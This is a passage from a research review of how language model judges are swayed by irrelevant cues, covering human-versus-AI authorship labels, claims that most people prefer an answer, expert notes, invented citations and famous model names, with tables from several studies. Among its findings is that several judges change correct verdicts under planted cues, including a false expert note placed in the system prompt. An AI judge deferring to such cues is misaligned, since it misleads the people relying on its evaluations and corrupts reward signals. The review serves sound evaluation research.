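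The document-specific effects remained. The persistent part again made up about 63% of the label-related variance for GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 4 Argon, and 18% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. These estimates are much more reliable because they draw on 90 texts, and their close match with the first study suggests that the pattern comes from the judge rather than from Popov's writing.

The way a file reaches the judge may matter as much as its name. The service Popov used removes the names of uploaded files, so he put the name into the prompt as text. In a small check with the exam answer and Claude Sonnet 5.5, adding the name Claude this way raised the score by 0.69. The name made no difference when another Claude model passed the same text to the judge, and it lowered the score by 0.28 when the judge opened an uploaded file. This check covered only one document and one judge, but it is a good reason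 to run tests through the same software that will handle the real documents.

### Human and AI labels on literary style

In Popov's second study, scores were about a tenth of a point higher with a human name than with an AI name. Comparisons of literary texts have produced far larger effects, including in an experiment that gave people and models the same task and in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, where all six judges favoured the label "human" over "LLM" on stories.

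Haverals and Martin (2026), in *The Human-Authorship Halo*, used Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style* (1947), which tells one trivial story about a bus passenger in 99 styles. They took 30 versions in English translation and had GPT-4 rewrite the story in the same 30 styles. For each style, 556 people and 13 models chose which of the two texts matched it better. Some saw no authorship labels, some saw correct labels and some saw the labels swapped.

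| Share choosing GPT-4's text | People | Models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No labels | 55.3% | 49.4% |
| Correct labels | 47.8% | 29.8% |
| Swapped labels | 61.5% | 64.1% |
| Shift towards the human label | 13.7 points | 34.3 points |

Every one of the 13 models shifted further than people did on average. GPT-3.5 Turbo shifted most and Llama 4 Maverick least.

The original labels were "Human-written, by Queneau (transl. Wright)" and "AI-generated, written by GPT-4", so a judge might have deferred to a celebrated author. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test on the models with "Human-authored" and "AI-authored", and again with "written by a human" and "written by an award-winning AI". The shift was about as large each time, so Queneau's fame does not explain it.

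The effect does not depend on GPT-4's writing either. In a second study, 14 models each rewrote the story in all 30 styles and then judged one another's versions against Queneau's. The labels shifted choices towards the version labelled human by an average of 25.8 points, and swapping the labels changed a judge's choice in 32.5% of cases. Together, these figures imply that about 29 choices in 100 moved towards the human label and about 3 moved away from it. Unlike the name Claude in Popov's test, these labels mostly shifted choices in one direction.

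The size of the effect varied greatly with the text. For the Cockney version, the models chose GPT-4's text in 23% of runs with correct labels and in 90% with swapped ones. People shifted by only 12 points on the same pair. For some other styles, the shift was close to zero or slightly reversed. The figures for each style come from about 40 runs per condition, so the exact values are uncertain.

One of the styles, the lipogram, can be checked against a rule because the text must avoid a chosen letter, in this case "e". The human version obeys the rule and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models still chose GPT-4's version in 64% of runs when it was labeled as human-written, up from 29% when it was labeled as AI-written. People chose it less often under the human label, 18% of the time compared with 39% under the AI label.

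### Logical fallacies, where people moved more

A different task reversed the ranking of people and models. In *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026), 505 people in the United States rated the logic of comments on news articles from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as an appeal to tradition. At the start, one group read that all the comments came from a human, another that they came from an AI, and a third that they came from a mixture of the two. A control group read nothing about the source. GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, one per prompt, with the same statements about the source in their instructions.

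| Judge | Flawed comments: human label | Flawed comments: AI label | Sound comments: human label | Sound comments: AI label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People | 3.35 | 2.53 | 3.77 | 3.81 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.83 | 2.58 | 3.50 | 3.23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.41 | 2.29 | 3.67 | 3.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.22 | 2.18 | 3.00 | 2.67 |

People rated the flawed comments 0.82 points higher when they believed a human had written them. The human label seems to have made raters less critical, and they also finished faster. The label "human with AI assistance" had the same effect, with flawed comments averaging 3.37, while "AI with human assistance" had an effect similar to that of the plain AI label.

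The label had a statistically significant overall effect on the models' ratings, and all six differences in the table favour the human label, by 0.20 points on average. Nahar and colleagues nevertheless describe the models as largely stable, because no difference between two labels was significant for any single model after correction for multiple comparisons. On sound comments, the label changed the models' ratings more than people's, by 0.21 to 0.33 points against −0.04. People were swayed more than the models when the reasoning was bad, which is where being swayed does the most harm.

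### Why the two results differ

The age of the judges may explain part of the difference between the two studies, but not all of it. Haverals and Martin's models came out between 2023 and mid-2025, and the other study included the newer GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. But Gemini 2.5 Flash was a judge in both, and it shifted further than the average person on literary style and much less than people did on flawed comments.

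The tasks also differ in how much they depend on taste. Judging whether a passage sounds like a Cockney speaker is partly subjective, and a judge without a firm view has more reason to rely on the author's identity, whereas a fallacy is visible in the argument itself. The lipogram complicates this explanation, because its rule leaves no room for taste and the models still followed the label. A clear standard probably reduces a label's influence only if the judge can check the text against it. Language models are poor at tracking individual letters, so they may not have noticed the lipogram's mistakes.

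The wording of the labels matters less than where they appear. Neutral wording did not shrink the effect in the literary style test, but every version of that test placed a human text directly beside an AI text, which can lead the judge to treat the contrast as relevant. In the fallacy study, each prompt contained one comment and one general statement about its source, with no other comment for comparison.

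The format of the verdict may explain even more, because an effect that hardly changes a score can still reverse a close comparison. Without labels, the models in Haverals and Martin's study chose GPT-4's text 49.4% of the time, so many pairs may have been close enough for a small effect to decide them. In Saraf and colleagues' test, where the same judges gave both votes and ratings, labels also changed the votes far more than the ratings.

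The small average shifts that Popov measured in 2026 judges therefore give little assurance about comparisons. His judges scored each text separately, and in none of these experiments did judges of that generation see a human label and an AI label side by side. An operator who wants to compare human and AI texts with such a judge should swap the labels on a sample of close pairs and count how often its choice changes.

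## Statements that most people prefer one answer

A majority statement gives the judge a verdict but no reason for it, and most judges from 2023 followed such statements. In a 2025 test, the statements lowered the accuracy of five judges by an average of 17 to 38 points on preference pairs but hardly lowered it on exam questions.

### "85% of people believe that System Star is better"

CoBBLEr, the 2023 benchmark in which 16 models judged one another's answers, included a majority test. Koo and colleagues showed each judge a question, a reference answer and two replies under the aliases System Star and System Square. Below the replies, they added a statement that 85% of people believed one of the systems was better. The judge had to name the better system without explaining its choice.

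The published rate is the share of pairs in which the judge followed the statement, and guessing would produce a rate of 0.25. That level only makes sense if each pair appeared twice, with the statement backing a different answer each time, and counted only if the judge followed it both times. A judge that tossed a coin would do so in 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 of pairs. (Koo and colleagues describe this switch for their human raters, but they use the same chance level for the models.)

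Only a judge that guesses would score about 0.25, the rate Koo and colleagues expect from an unbiased judge. A judge that ignores the statement and prefers the same answer both times follows it once and contradicts it once, so it scores 0, as does a judge that always opposes the majority. A judge can also score low because it rarely gives a usable reply. Llama 65B scored 0.0, but it gave a usable reply to only 3% of the majority prompts.

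Ten of the 16 judges scored above 0.70, and the highest, a small model called MPT, scored 0.95. The table shows the eight judges that Koo and colleagues also tested with the line "0% of people prefer" a system. In the last column, the added line gave an irrelevant detail about one system, such as that it likes to eat apples and oranges.

| Judge | 85% majority | 0% majority | Irrelevant detail |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
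| GPT-4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ChatGPT | 0.86 | 0.0 | 0.06 |
| Cohere | 0.82 | 0.0 | 0.14 |
| Baize | 0.82 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| WizardLM | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| InstructGPT | 0.85 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| Alpaca | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Vicuna | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Human raters | 0.47 | not tested | 0.35 |

ChatGPT and Vicuna have similar rates in the first column for different reasons. ChatGPT chose the named system when told that 85% of people preferred it and stopped when the figure was 0%, so it did respond to the claim. Vicuna chose the named system about 80% of the time in all three tests. It apparently picked whichever system the extra line mentioned, so its 0.81 is hardly evidence of deference to a majority. Koo and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about Vicuna from the 0% test alone, and suspect the same of Alpaca and InstructGPT.

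GPT-4's zeros probably mean that the statements did not affect its choices. If it had been choosing against majorities, it should have picked the system that nobody preferred, but it did not.

The human raters were crowd workers, and three of them compared each of the 750 pairs. Their rate of 0.47 is lower than most of the models' rates but well above chance, so replacing these judges with people would have reduced the problem but not removed it.

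### Does a bigger majority persuade more?

CALM, the 2024 benchmark described earlier, varied the size of the claimed majority. The next table shows the share of verdicts that changed, calculated from the robustness rates that Ye and colleagues published. The averages are new calculations.

| Claimed majority | Average of six judges | Claude-3.5 | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 32% | 44% | 23% |
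| 70% | 32% | 39% | 21% |
| 80% | 30% | 36% | 20% |
| 90% | 30% | 37% | 20% |

Telling the judges that 90% of people preferred an answer changed no more verdicts than telling them 60% did. Claude-3.5 changed fewer verdicts at 90%, though with 150 pairs the 7-point gap could be chance. These judges seem to have reacted to the claim that a majority exists, and little to its size.

There is another possible reading, because the statement does not say how many people voted. Suppose that voters decide independently and each picks the better answer 55% of the time. If m of them prefer one answer and n the other, their votes multiply the odds in favour of the first answer by

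(0.55 / 0.45)^(m − n)

With ten voters, the size of the majority matters a lot, since a 6–4 split multiplies the odds by 1.5 and a 9–1 split by 5. With a hundred voters, a 60–40 split already multiplies the odds by 55, enough to overrule almost any judge, so a larger majority would add little. Assuming a large crowd would therefore justify treating 60% and 90% alike, but it would also lead a judge to follow nearly every majority. These judges changed only about three verdicts in ten, some of them by chance, so they seem to have given the statement a modest, roughly fixed weight.

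An operator can learn more by testing a judge with small percentages than with large ones. The statement "10% of people believe that Assistant B is better" is a reason to prefer Assistant A, so a judge that moves towards B after reading it, as Vicuna did, is reacting to the mention of B.

Lukassen and colleagues repeated the CALM test with the majority always backing the worse answer. The excess was 15 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 3 for GPT-4o, compared with 22 and 13 in CALM. For the five text-writing judges of 2026, it was between 1 and 6. The choice of pairs and the settings may account for the lower figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, since Lukassen and colleagues used all 439 pairs instead of 150, and CALM ran its judges at a temperature of 0.7. Newer judges cannot explain this drop, because both tests used the same two models.

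### Preference pairs and exam questions

Wang and colleagues, whose work on expert endorsements appeared above, reported the largest majority effects since CoBBLEr. They used eight datasets with 100 items each. Four are preference datasets, and four contain ten-option exam questions in mathematics, chemistry, history and psychology. The five judges were GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B, DeepSeek-V3 and two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and a smaller model distilled from it. Each judge ran three times at a temperature of 0.7.

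The added statement was always that most people preferred a wrong answer. One item asked for the best restaurant nearby. Both answers explained that an AI has no location, and were followed by the claim that 90% of people believe option A is better. The judge had to reply with a single letter.

| Dataset | Accuracy without statement | Accuracy with statement | Verdicts unchanged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
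| Emerton-DPO (varied tasks) | 73% | 35% | 56% |
| Orca-DPO (academic queries) | 72% | 46% | 69% |
| Py-DPO (programming) | 76% | 57% | 81% |
| Truthy-DPO (factual accuracy) | 64% | 47% | 83% |
| Mathematics | 57% | 53% | 67% |
| Chemistry | 50% | 50% | 59% |
| History | 73% | 71% | 86% |
| Psychology | 79% | 77% | 89% |

On Emerton-DPO, the judges on average lost more than half of their correct verdicts, and their accuracy fell below chance. GPT-4o was the one exception, losing only 4 to 11 points on the preference datasets, while Llama 3.3 lost 56 on Emerton-DPO.

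The drops in accuracy on exam questions are small enough to be due to chance. In mathematics, the paper's four measurements of average accuracy ranged from 57% to 61% even without a cue.

Some of the underlying figures look wrong, because both reasoning models have the same three numbers for history as for psychology. DeepSeek-R1, for example, has 82%, 80% and 93% in both subjects. In the paper's expert test, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy without a cue was 69% in history and 82% in psychology, so someone may have copied the psychology figures into the history columns. The other three judges changed by at most 3 points in history, so the conclusion still holds.

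Llama 3.3's figures are also inconsistent. Its accuracy fell 30 percentage points on Py-DPO, yet only 23% of its verdicts reportedly changed. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of changed verdicts, so the two numbers probably come from different runs. The same problem appears on Truthy-DPO, where accuracy fell 28 points and 19% of verdicts reportedly changed. The direction of the effect is clear enough, but its exact size for any single judge remains uncertain.

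### Many changed verdicts, little lost accuracy

In chemistry, 41% of verdicts changed on average while accuracy stayed at 50%. GPT-4o changed 63% of its verdicts, and its accuracy fell by 10 points. When a question has two options, every changed verdict turns a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse, but with ten options a judge can also move from one wrong answer to another without affecting accuracy.

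Most of GPT-4o's changes in verdict were probably due to chance. Wang and colleagues did not rerun the unchanged prompts, but they tested irrelevant sentences, such as one saying that an answer will go hiking at the weekend. In chemistry, those sentences changed 58% to 63% of GPT-4o's verdicts, and the majority statement changed no more than that.

This explanation does not hold for Llama 3.3. The majority statement changed 45% of its chemistry verdicts, compared with 12% to 18% for irrelevant sentences, yet Llama's accuracy rose from 35% to 43%. Llama had answered most of these questions wrongly, so it could have moved from its own wrong answers to the majority's without losing accuracy. Wang and colleagues do not report how often judges chose the option that the majority backed. Without that count, the figure of "at most 4 points of accuracy" does not show that the majority statement had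 no influence. A test with more than two options should count moves towards the option that the majority is said to prefer.

### Why expert statements showed the opposite pattern

The same five judges showed the opposite pattern with statements of authority. As described earlier, those statements lowered their scores by 11 to 17 points on the exam questions but had little effect, or a helpful one, on the preference pairs. A good explanation has to account for both patterns.

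Uncertainty about which answer is better seems the most natural explanation for why these statements sway judges. Ye and colleagues suggest that judges are more easily swayed on preference data because the two answers are often nearly equal in quality. Wang and colleagues summarise a reasoning trace that is consistent with this. The judge first notes that both answers contain the same facts. After reading that 90% of people prefer one, it looks for something it may have missed, then credits that answer for its extra context.

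But average accuracy did not fall in chemistry, where judges got only half of the questions right and uncertainty should also have made them vulnerable. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell 10 points from 92% in mathematics, its strongest subject. Uncertainty also does not explain why statements of authority did not change most preference verdicts.

The number of options could explain why experts had more influence on exam questions, since an endorsement is stronger evidence when there are ten options. It doesn't explain the results for majorities, because the same reasoning predicts that they would also have more influence on exam questions.

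The wording of the statements explains more. For a pair of answers, Wang and colleagues' example of an authority statement is a parenthetical reference to a book supposedly from Oxford University Press, with no indication of which answer is better. For an exam question, their example is a Harvard professor who states which option is right. The majority statement on preference pairs also indicates which answer is better, and it had a large effect. Brown and colleagues found the same thing when they tested the parts of their notes separately, since a note that named a source but asserted nothing had no more effect than a placebo.

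Majorities may have had only a small effect on exam questions because popularity is less relevant there. Which of two chatty replies is better depends partly on what people like, so a majority's preference is evidence of which is better. An answer's popularity is weaker evidence in chemistry, where a professor's opinion is strong evidence. If this explanation is right, the judges weighed their sources fairly sensibly and went wrong because the statements were false.

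This account is plausible but untested, and one result does not fit it well. *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) measured changes in scores on nine datasets, several of them factual. Majority statements shifted scores about twice as much as authority cues on average, and shifted them more on eight of the nine datasets. Resistance to majorities on factual questions may therefore depend on the judge, the wording, or whether the judge chooses between two answers or scores them.

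A direct test would compare "most people believe X is right" with "an expert believes X is right". The experimenter would add each sentence to the same exam questions, once with all ten options and once with only two, and to a set of preference pairs. If the source's relevance matters, the expert version should sway judges more on exam questions, whether they have ten options or two.

### Friends, experts and other models

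"Most people" is a vague source, since the majority could be a product's users, a panel of specialists or several other language model judges. Two experiments from 2026 varied who was in the majority. Both asked models to answer questions themselves, so they don't measure how models judge other models' answers.

In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) gave four models 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three datasets, covering reading comprehension, multi-step reasoning and moral judgment. Each prompt reported that one, three, five or nine friends, experts or other language models had given the same answer. The group was right half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as a group of nine.

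| Task | Nine experts | Nine language models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading comprehension | 37% | 16% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39% | 16% |
| Moral judgment | 64% | 39% |

Friends had about the same influence as language models, within 2 points on every task. Some of the agreement with a wrong group is coincidence, because on a yes-or-no question every mistake matches that group's answer. Without any group, the tested models got 10% to 12% of the reading questions wrong. Nine wrong language models added only about 5 points to that error rate, and nine wrong experts added about 25.

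The effect increased with the size of the group, unlike the effect of the percentage in CALM. A count of people may be easier to interpret than a percentage of an unknown number, but no experiment has compared the two.

For one model, Llama 3.3 70B, Bajaj and Tiganj also measured how much a group that gave the wrong answer shifted the probabilities of "yes" and "no" on the reading questions. Nine friends multiplied the odds of the group's answer by about 10, nine language models by about 40, and nine experts by almost 3,000. Even a tenfold change often does not alter the final answer if the model was already sure, so counting changed answers understates how much a group affects a model's confidence.

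When one human and one language model disagreed, the judge models rarely changed their initial answers. When they did, they moved towards a human expert in 81% to 95% of cases but towards a friend in 28% to 40%. They gave slightly less weight to an ordinary person than to another model.

Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026), in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, tested whether a model follows its own kind. They gave 12 open models tasks with one correct answer, from comparing the lengths of lines to science questions and logic puzzles, together with the answers of seven peers who all made the same mistake. The models abandoned their own answer for the group's in 13.3% of trials when the peers had no label. Labels changed that rate:

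| Division into groups | Peers from the model's own group | Peers from the other group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI and human | 17.4% | 11.8% |
| Own model family and GPT | 16.4% | 6.9% |
| "Group Blue" and "Group Green" | 16.4% | 4.2% |

The arbitrary colour groups produced the largest gap. This is hard to defend as a sensible weighing of evidence, because membership of Group Green has no bearing on a peer's reliability. Human majorities were an exception among the outsiders, since their rate of 11.8% did not differ significantly from the rate for unlabelled peers. The increase for the model's own family was not significant either. When the models reasoned step by step before answering, the rate for unlabelled peers fell to 6.7% and most of the differences between groups disappeared.

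Soffer and colleagues also let one peer give the correct answer. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people compared the lengths of lines, a single ally cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. But when the wrong majority came from the model's own group, an ally from that group had no effect on conformity, and an ally from the other group raised it to 21.4%. A prompt that reports a split vote is therefore not necessarily safer than one that reports a unanimous vote.

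In both studies, ordinary people had no more influence than AI models, and Bajaj and Tiganj's results suggest that experts have much more. This matters most for judging when an operator shows one judge the votes of others. The way the voters are described could affect the verdict, and a panel described as experts could distort it more than one described as users. But neither study asked a model to choose between two similar answers, the task on which Wang and colleagues found the largest effects, so the two studies' percentages may understate how much the same groups would sway a judge. An operator who passes votes to a judge should test the prompt's exact description of the voters on pairs of similar answers, with the votes favoring each answer in turn.

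## How the effects differ between judge models

No newer, larger or reasoning model resists all of these cues. The language model judges of 2026 change fewer verdicts than GPT-3.5 Turbo in response to majority statements and famous model names, but they react more strongly to invented references. Reasoning seems to help most when the judge can work out the answer for itself. Among four judges with tools, the most accurate one was swayed most often by a false note from an expert.

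### Fifteen judges on the same prompts

Lukassen and colleagues ran nine of CALM's twelve bias tests, and three of their own, on all 15 of their judges. CALM had also tested two of these judges, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, in 2024. Five others are language models from 2026, and the remaining eight are typed decision models, which return probabilities instead of text. At least five of those eight are Qwen language models further trained to score options.

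The table shows the excess, which is the number of verdicts per 100 that each cue changed beyond chance. Bold marks a bias under the earlier rule that the whole 95% interval must lie above 5. In the test of model names, the worse answer always had the more famous name.

| Judge | Type | Citation on worse answer | Citation on better answer | Majority statement | Model names |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
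| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Text, 2024 | **13** | 7 | **15** | **10** |
| GPT-4o | Text, 2024 | **12** | **14** | 3 | 6 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Text, 2026 | **32** | **29** | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Text, 2026 | **14** | **31** | 6 | 2 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Text, 2026 | 9 | **35** | 5 | 1 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Text, 2026 | **12** | **26** | 3 | 6 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Text, 2026 | 12 | **29** | 6 | 1 |
| Jev 1.13 | Typed | **12** | **29** | **20** | 2 |
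| Kev 4B | Typed | **15** | **22** | **19** | **15** |
| Tev1 4B | Typed | **15** | **23** | 4 | **21** |
| Solar Decide | Typed | 8 | **12** | 3 | 8 |
| D1 | Typed | **18** | **30** | 7 | **8** |
| Perplexity Decider | Typed | **16** | **38** | **26** | 4 |
| Clef | Typed | **17** | **34** | **27** | 5 |
| Clef Flash | Typed | **12** | 8 | **12** | 7 |

A cue may still sway a judge even if the figure is not bold. None of the five text-writing judges of 2026 has a bold figure for majority statements, but only GPT-6.1 Sol's interval lies entirely below 5. The other four results are unclear. Claude Sonnet 5.5's interval, for instance, runs from 4 to 9. Solar Decide has few bold figures partly because it changes about one verdict in ten when the same prompt is repeated, which widens its intervals.

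The excess also doesn't show the direction of a change. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, model names changed 10 verdicts in 100 beyond chance, but the share going to the famous name rose by only 1 percentage point, so the names affected this judge's verdicts without making it favor the famous one. For Claude Haiku 5.5, the excess was only 6 in 100, but the famous name's share rose by 10 points. It was the only text-writing judge that clearly favored the famous name.

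### Newer and larger judges

GPT-3.5 Turbo was much more susceptible to majority statements than any judge from 2026, but GPT-4o already resisted them about as well as the newer judges do. The Claude models seem to have improved more. In CALM, a majority statement changed about 30% of Claude-3.5's verdicts beyond chance, compared with 6% for Claude Sonnet 5.5 in the later test, although the two tests used different pairs and settings.

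Citations show the opposite trend. Attaching a reference to the better answer changed 7 verdicts in 100 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 14 for GPT-4o and 26 to 35 for the 2026 judges. Averaged over all twelve tests, which also cover the order, length and tone of the answers, the median text-writing judge of 2026 had an excess of 9.7, compared with 8.7 for GPT-4o. On these tests, two years of development changed which cues sway judges but did not make them more robust overall.

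Price is also a poor predictor of how much these cues sway a judge. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cost $7.28 per 1,000 judgments and Claude Haiku 5.5 cost $0.31, but their intervals overlap for all four cues in the table.

The effect of size is harder to assess because most developers do not publish their models' sizes. Four of the typed models allow a rough comparison. Kev and Tev1 have 4 billion parameters, while Perplexity Decider and Clef come from a Qwen model with 27 billion. The larger pair were swayed less by model names (4 and 5, against 15 and 21) but more by majorities (26 and 27, against 19 and 4). The models' training also differed, so size may not explain either gap.

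The effect of capability is clearer when the comparison includes very weak judges. In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured the harmful flip rate, the share of correct verdicts that a cue overturns, for 11 text-writing judges. A majority statement overturned 44% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's correct verdicts, 20% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 9% of those by o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), a study of moral reasoning, similarly reports that less capable models changed their answers almost in proportion to the number of dissenters, while more capable ones mostly kept theirs until the opposition was unanimous.

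Small models trained specifically for judging were still swayed by authoritative references in tests by Zhou and colleagues. When the researchers rewrote the worse answer to include such references, Prometheus, a judge with 7 billion parameters, lost 63% of its correct verdicts. The other three specialised judges lost 22% to 42%, and Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose model of similar size, lost 13%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost only 3%, but the researchers never added references to the better answer, so references may have made Claude less likely to choose an answer rather than having no effect.

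### A typed decision model and the model it came from

At the median, typed decision models cost 37 times less than the text-writing language models of 2026 and answer six times as fast, which makes them attractive as replacement judges. Six of the eight typed models also repeated more than 99.7% of their verdicts on pairs from the preference datasets. This consistency inflates their robustness rate, on which the median typed model scores higher than the median 2026 language model in eight of eleven tests. Once Lukassen and colleagues subtract chance, the typed model is more robust in only three.

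Perplexity Decider and Clef both come from Qwen3.8-27B, which was also tested as a judge, so their results can be compared with Qwen's. When a majority statement backed the worse answer, that answer's share of verdicts rose by 9 percentage points with Qwen, 26 with Perplexity Decider and 27 with Clef. An invented reference on the better answer lowered that answer's share by 38 points with both Qwen and Perplexity Decider and by 34 with Clef. Turning the language model into a typed one thus seems to have strengthened the effect of majority statements but barely changed the effect of references.

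Lukassen and colleagues can't say whether the cause is the further training, the form of the request, the lack of a written explanation, or the way the verdict is read from the model. They did vary the form of the request, which made a large difference for Clef. When the question, the answers and the majority statement were in one block of text, the statement changed 27% of Clef's verdicts. It changed 7% when the same text was divided into separate fields, and 4% when there was a separate question for each criterion, such as accuracy or depth. Perplexity Decider improved much less, from 26% to about 20%. Model names, however, changed more of Clef's verdicts in separate fields (14%) than in one block (5%). None of these percentages is corrected for chance. An operator therefore has to test a typed model in the exact format it will receive.

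Typed models also responded to the size of the majority, which hardly affected the judges in CALM. All eight changed more verdicts when the claimed majority was 90% than when it was 60%, and the median share of verdicts changed rose from 13% to 20%.

### Why cues mostly flip close verdicts

A typed model returns a probability, which shows how sure it was before the cue was added. Suppose a majority statement doubles the odds of the worse answer. A judge that first gave the better answer a probability of 60% would drop to 43% (odds of 1.5 to 0.75) and change its verdict, while one that started at 90% would drop to 82% (odds of 9 to 4.5) and still choose the better answer.

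The results of Lukassen and colleagues are consistent with this. In their regression, each 0.1 increase in the judge's probability for its original verdict roughly halved the odds of a flip. Excluding emotional tone and citations on the better answer, three in five flipped verdicts had started with a probability below 0.7, compared with about a quarter of all verdicts. An operator could send verdicts below 0.7 to a second judge.

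This precaution has limits. A citation on the better answer flipped 14% of the verdicts that a typed model had given with a probability above 0.9. A second judge given the same cue may also make the same mistake. A 2026 language model changed its verdict on 27% of the prompts where a typed model had done so, and on only 10% of the others. A probability of 0.7 also doesn't mean the same thing for every model, and better-calibrated models were not less biased. On the preference pairs, Solar Decide had an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 67%, while D1 had an average confidence of 78% and an accuracy of 75%.

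A cue can also move a judge's probability without changing its verdict. When the worse answer came with a majority statement or a citation, the median typed model's probability moved by more than 0.10 on roughly a fifth of the prompts while its verdict stayed the same. This is harmless if the operator only wants to know which answer won, but it distorts training if the probability is used as the reward.

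### Reasoning models and their base models

Wang and colleagues chose judges that let them compare two reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families. They compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, and Llama 3.3 with R1-70b, a version of Llama 3.3 trained to reason like R1. The next table shows the average change in accuracy for each cue across four datasets, in percentage points, as calculated for this report.

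| Judge | False majority, preference pairs | False authority, exam questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-V3 | −33 | −22 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (reasoning) | −21 | −11 |
| Llama 3.3 | −37 | −14 |
| R1-70b (reasoning) | −28 | −20 |
| GPT-4o | −7 | −7 |

Both reasoning models lost less accuracy to majority cues than their counterparts, although the paper's text calls reasoning models more vulnerable to majorities. GPT-4o, which isn't a reasoning model, lost the least. When it is included, the two groups' average losses are similar, at 25 points for the ordinary models and 24 for the reasoning models.

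Each average is based on 400 items. Assuming all the runs are independent, the margin of error on the gap between two losses is about 10 points. DeepSeek-R1's advantage over V3 is just above that margin for both cues, but the gaps between Llama 3.3 and R1-70b are within it. R1-70b's results are also inconsistent. Its accuracy in mathematics without any cue was 37% in one of the paper's tests and 57% in another.

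The results by subject suggest that reasoning helps more when a model can calculate the answer than when it has to remember a fact. With a false authority statement, V3 lost 27 points in mathematics and R1 lost only 3. In chemistry, V3 lost 31 and R1 lost 13. The losses were almost equal in history, at 18 and 17, and both models lost 12 in psychology. In mathematics, R1 can work out its own answer and compare it with the professor's opinion.

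*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tested Qwen3-4B with reasoning switched on and off, which gives a cleaner comparison than one between different models. When told that 90% of people preferred one answer, the judge kept 87% of its verdicts without reasoning and 92% with it. When a label identified an assistant as "Qwen3", "ChatGPT" or "Human Expert", it kept 91% without reasoning and 93% with it.

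Reasoning mainly made the judge steadier in general, rather than more resistant to majorities or names in particular. When Jayarao and colleagues added irrelevant sentences, such as one about volunteering at an animal shelter, reasoning raised the figure from 89% to 94%. The majority statement lowered the figure by 2.6 points more than an irrelevant sentence did without reasoning, and by 2.0 points more with it. The gain on the name test came almost entirely from one of the four question categories, the one that tests reasoning. Averaged over the other three, the judge kept slightly fewer verdicts with reasoning than without.

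### Capable judges and the false expert note

Brown and colleagues provide the strongest evidence that capable models have not learned to judge for themselves, despite the improvement against majority statements. Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of their four judges when no note was present, but it also lost the largest share of its correct verdicts to the false expert note. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from the same developer and nearly as accurate, lost a much smaller share.

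To find out how the judges went wrong, Brown and colleagues had three models compare each judge's record with and without the note and vote on one of three causes. In 75% of Opus's harmful flips and 67% of Sonnet's, the judge investigated much as it did without the note and reached the correct conclusion, then reversed its verdict to agree with the note. The two open models failed in more varied ways, which also included stopping the search at the first sign that the note was right and inventing evidence for it. Opus was one of the three voters and broke ties, so the exact shares deserve some caution.

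The Claude judges' flip rate rose with the number of steps they took (a correlation of 0.21 for Opus and 0.23 for Sonnet), whereas it fell for the two open models. Brown and colleagues conclude that telling such a judge to look harder would not solve the problem. That may be right, but the correlation is weak evidence for it, since difficult runs probably take more steps and also leave the judge less certain.

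I don't think these results contradict those on majorities. An expert's statement that some requirements remain unmet reports a finding the judge could have missed, while "Most people prefer Answer B" does not. The expert's note was also in the system prompt, where a judge normally finds instructions it is supposed to follow. A model could get better at dismissing popularity and still defer to a specific claim from a source it takes to be its operator. No experiment has yet tested both cues on the same 2026 judges.

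### Whether resistance to one cue predicts resistance to another

Lukassen and colleagues calculated how much of the variation in typed models' probability shifts came from each part of the experiment. The choice of test explained 25%, the choice of model 1.4%, and the specific pairing of model and test another 6%. Models thus differed more in which cues swayed them than in how easily they were swayed overall.

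Rank correlations, which run from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse order, give a similar result. In a new calculation from the table of 15 judges, the majority and model-name effects have a correlation of about −0.7 across the eight typed models. Jev is the least affected by names and among the most affected by majorities, and the reverse is true of Tev1. The correlation between the effects of majorities and of citations attached to the better answer is about 0.6. Chance could produce either value with only eight models.

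The 11 judges tested by Zhou and colleagues vary more in ability, and their scores on the reference and majority tests have a correlation of about 0.7, also calculated for this report. Most of that correlation comes from the gap between weak and strong judges, and it is zero among the four most accurate. Of those four, Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best on the reference test and third best on the majority test.

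Even within one kind of cue, a ranking of judges by sensitivity can be unreliable. Marioriyad and colleagues describe GPT-4o as more sensitive to cues than Gemini 2.5 Flash, but GPT-4o had the larger shift in only two of the six authorship comparisons they ran on both judges.

A published ranking can therefore help to exclude a poor judge, but it is of little use for choosing among several good ones, because that choice depends on what the prompts contain. GPT-6.1 Sol is a better choice than Jev if the judge might see vote counts. But it is a concern where answers contain unchecked references, because it has the largest excess of all 15 judges when the reference is on the worse answer, and its apparent accuracy there would hide the problem.

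## Whether the judge's explanation reveals the cue

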